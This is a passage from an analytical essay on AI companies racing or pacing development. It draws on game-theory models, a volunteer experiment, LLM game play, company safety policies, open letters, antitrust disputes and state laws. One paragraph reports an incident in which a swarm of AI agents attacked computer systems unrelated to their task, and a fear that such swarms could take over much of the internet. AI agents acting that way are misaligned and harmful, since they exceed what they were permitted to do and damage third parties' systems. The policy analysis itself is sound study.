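The sceptics also argue that companies would lobby for a collective slowdown if they wanted one, and that they were not doing so. That evidence looks weaker now that several AI chief executives have called for pacing, which means advancing AI capabilities only as fast as safety research and institutions can keep up.

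### Firms that can watch each other and respond

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would pace themselves without a government making them. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment, and each sees what the other does. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the leading firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, both firms run a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

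A firm that races goes at top speed whatever happens. Two firms pace when they are level at the safe limit and advance only as fast as safety research does. If one firm is slightly ahead, it can slow down and let the other catch up.

The table below shows each firm's expected payoff, per unit of its current profits, in one example. Safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and the disaster rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. At top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. Both firms discount future profits at a rate of 3.

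| Disaster rate | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

When the disaster rate is below 0.5, both firms prefer to race, because racing together makes their profits grow faster and the risk is too small to outweigh the gain. They are therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, but their racing still creates an externality. The public might prefer that they not race, since the firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster.

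Between 0.5 and 1, both firms would be better off pacing, but each would race if it expected the other to race forever. Above 1, a leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain. But if AI is already far ahead of safety, the leader may keep racing even at a high disaster rate, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

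AI companies often have models that they have not yet released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before the other responds. At a disaster rate of 0.7, secret racing is worth about 0.39 if the delay is 0.1 units of time and 0.43 if it is 0.5, compared with 0.40 for pacing, so the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short. At the highest disaster rate in the table, they can sustain it however long the delay is. At the lowest, they cannot sustain it even with a short delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator such as the nonprofit METR.

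In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is irreversible. They find that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If the firms cannot monitor each other well, they fall into a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will stop first.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that openness about capabilities often raises the risk, but teams in their model choose their safety level only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up as well. The rival knows this, so it has less reason to speed up.

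That threat works only if there are later rounds in which to carry it out, and the race in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has no finish line. Abraham and colleagues point out that if players repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, they will defect in the last round and therefore in every earlier one. In their repeated model, AGI can arrive in any round and end the game. Suppose each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives, with the figures used above and c at 10. Mutual restraint then has to earn a country about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone would if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and 14 more if the chance is 50 percent. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early part of a race, but warns that a country that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system.

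## Evidence from experiments and from developers' conduct

In models where rivals can respond to each other, a developer's caution depends on what its rivals have just done. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines whether people behave the same way.

### A race between volunteers

Volunteers recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe earned 2.4 per round against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize of 100,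 and tied players split it.

Unsafe choices also built up the risk of a setback that would wipe out everything the player had earned. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Only players who won or tied faced it. In a nine-round race, these rules give the following expected payoffs:

| Maximum risk | Each player, if both are always Safe | Each player, if both are always Unsafe | A player who is Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe |
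|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At the two higher risks, players do much better if both stay Safe, but a player who takes a single Unsafe step wins the whole prize if the rival takes none. At 10 percent risk, two players who choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who stay Safe.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play Safe more often at a 90 percent maximum than at 60 percent, and they expected people who were more willing to gamble in a separate test to play Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10 percent group later. They then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward.

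The clearest pattern was that participants responded to their rival's last move. When the players were level and a participant had just played Safe, the participant's odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. For example, the chance of playing Unsafe would be about 65 percent instead of 50 percent.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of playing Unsafe. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out the participant's first-round choice. When the participant had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated odds of playing Unsafe rose with the lead instead.

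The rules may also explain part of it. A player too far behind to catch up earned more by playing Unsafe and risked nothing, because the setback hit only winners, but a developer losing a real race would still suffer in a shared catastrophe. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to competitive pressure, but not whether a common danger would restrain them. Every participant also had a rival, so there is no baseline for how carefully people would have played alone.

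Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same race with language models as the players. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for humans. When they tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. A model's choices may therefore be weak evidence of how it trades off safety against speed, and weaker evidence of what a company would do.

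### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies have planned in writing for what their rivals might do. In its *Charter* (2018), OpenAI warned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

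In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this amounts to a promise to feel no enmity toward a careful rival, and teams without enmity choose complete safety. But OpenAI decides for itself which rivals qualify and how close they are. In 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded and which presents itself as unusually careful. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI thinks the condition hasn't been met or no longer treats the promise as a guide.

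OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for handling severe risks, allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

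That last condition matters because, in the two-team race described earlier, safety fell as each team cut to a level below its rival's. If every developer followed this rule, none would cut safety first. But a single developer that didn't follow it could lead all the others to cut safety to just above its own level.

Anthropic had gone further in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which originally committed it to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that one developer's pause could make the world less safe if others went ahead without strong protections, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

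This is the same reasoning that makes a country in RAND's model accelerate once its rival does. It is sound if the rivals would continue and a pause would not influence them, but it also suits a company that wants to continue anyway. A company that sincerely held this view would slow down if its rivals did and would ask for rules that bound everyone. Anthropic did ask for such rules later in the year, but a market leader hoping to protect its position might do the same. We cannot tell from the public record whether Anthropic acted because it believed others would race anyway or used that claim as an excuse, because nobody has seen what it would do if its rivals stopped.

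### The calls for pacing

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could make capabilities grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the early number of signers, which later reached 1,386. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

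John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Such knowledge could lead to restraint if the race is a stag hunt, but not if it is a prisoner's dilemma. The letter is better evidence of what many people at these companies want than of what the companies would do, since the signers chose to sign and most of them don't set their employers' policies.

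Amodei made a more detailed proposal on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

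Amodei thought that earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
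2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei presented the other two as joint steps, so most of the restraint in the plan would be shared with rivals.

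Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs responded by endorsing a slower pace within nine hours. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all voiced support. If these leaders meant what they said, they would rather all slow down than all race, which is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

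Critics asked who would benefit. Fudenberg and Koh cite Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz among those who warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A slowdown that keeps companies in their current order benefits the leader most, and Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

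Anthropic's interests make Amodei's support for pacing weaker evidence of willingness to sacrifice, though they don't make him wrong about the risks. Support from a company that was behind, and had more to lose from a freeze, would be stronger evidence. Several such companies did express support, but doing so required no sacrifice at the time.

Antitrust law is another obstacle. On 18 September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Competitors that agree to improve their products more slowly do resemble a cartel, even if their purpose is to protect the public. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, whereas Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November,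 most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The villagers Ostrom studied could meet and agree on how many cows to graze, but AI companies that make a similar agreement may have to defend it in court.

### What companies have done since September

At the end of September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the White House was considering whether to make the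 framework binding. As signed, the accord gives the companies shared practices, but each company can abandon them when competition makes them a disadvantage.

The companies have made more progress on giving outsiders access. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of the evaluator METR access like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

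Monitoring helped the villagers Ostrom studied keep their agreements, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it harder to pace each other when they can hide their progress. Embedded evaluators could therefore make a future pacing agreement easier to trust. For now, they can mostly check whether a company is keeping its voluntary commitments.

Anthropic also made two promises about speed. In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. According to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Both are clearer evidence of restraint than a public statement, because they could reduce Anthropic's lead.

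But Anthropic's waiting period is short. Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days, so the company was asking for a common waiting period four to six times as long as the one it adopted alone. Anthropic also called its wait an experiment, so it did not make the binding promise that would change a rival's behaviour in the race models.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is much more critical. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the pledge to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He supposes that Anthropic might go through six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability, in which case six 14-day waits would add 84 days in total.

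Investors did not seem to punish Anthropic for slowing down. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. If investors had expected rivals to overtake the company during the delay, the price should have fallen. They may instead have thought the delay too small to matter, or hoped that regulation would protect Anthropic's lead. It's impossible to tell from a few hours of trading which explanation is right.

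Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that responsible behaviour can benefit a company even when no rule requires it. Many people join Anthropic because of some practice they admire, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. In the inequality from Askell and colleagues, it raises *b*, the payoff from being the only careful company. The mechanism is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce, but Amodei is describing his own company's success and doesn't compare it with cases where rivals didn't copy a practice. He also acknowledges that the mechanism works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

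### A common minimum set by law

State laws can make some practices compulsory, so that no company is disadvantaged by being the only one to adopt them. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 will add a requirement for annual independent audits in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this audit requirement as the first in any state.

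These laws mainly require companies to disclose what they do, and let them decide how much safety is enough. The New York law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. In the herders' example, a fine worked because it was larger than the gain from adding a cow, but a company that expected to gain months on its rivals would probably gain far more than $1 million.

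In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had helped pass all three laws. He also argued that transparency was no longer enough and that AI needed binding rules like those for aircraft, including technical testing. Anthropic's support for the New York law is hard to explain as an attempt to burden small competitors, because the revenue threshold exempts them. Its motive for supporting stricter rules is less clear, because a large company can afford extensive testing more easily than a small one.

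### What experts think competition adds

All the leading companies have had rivals for years, so neither their conduct nor a comparison of their safety spending can show how much safety work they would have done without competition.

Expert opinion gives an indirect estimate of how much competition matters. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts rated 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", in which racing for advantage makes companies or states more likely to release unsafe systems.

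Assuming organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts rated the expected harm from competitive dynamics at an average of 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest rating. On average, they gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of leading to catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance.

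The panel thought, however, that practical mitigations could reduce most of the danger it saw in racing. With those mitigations in place, it put the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics between 5 and 10 percent, while the chance from dangerous capabilities stayed above 10 percent.

These numbers are judgements about the future and don't measure how much competition has already reduced developers' care. The panel also overlaps with the research it might seem to confirm. Han, who worked on both experiments, and Blomquist, who wrote about AI safety as a public good, helped write the study, and many of its authors took part as experts.
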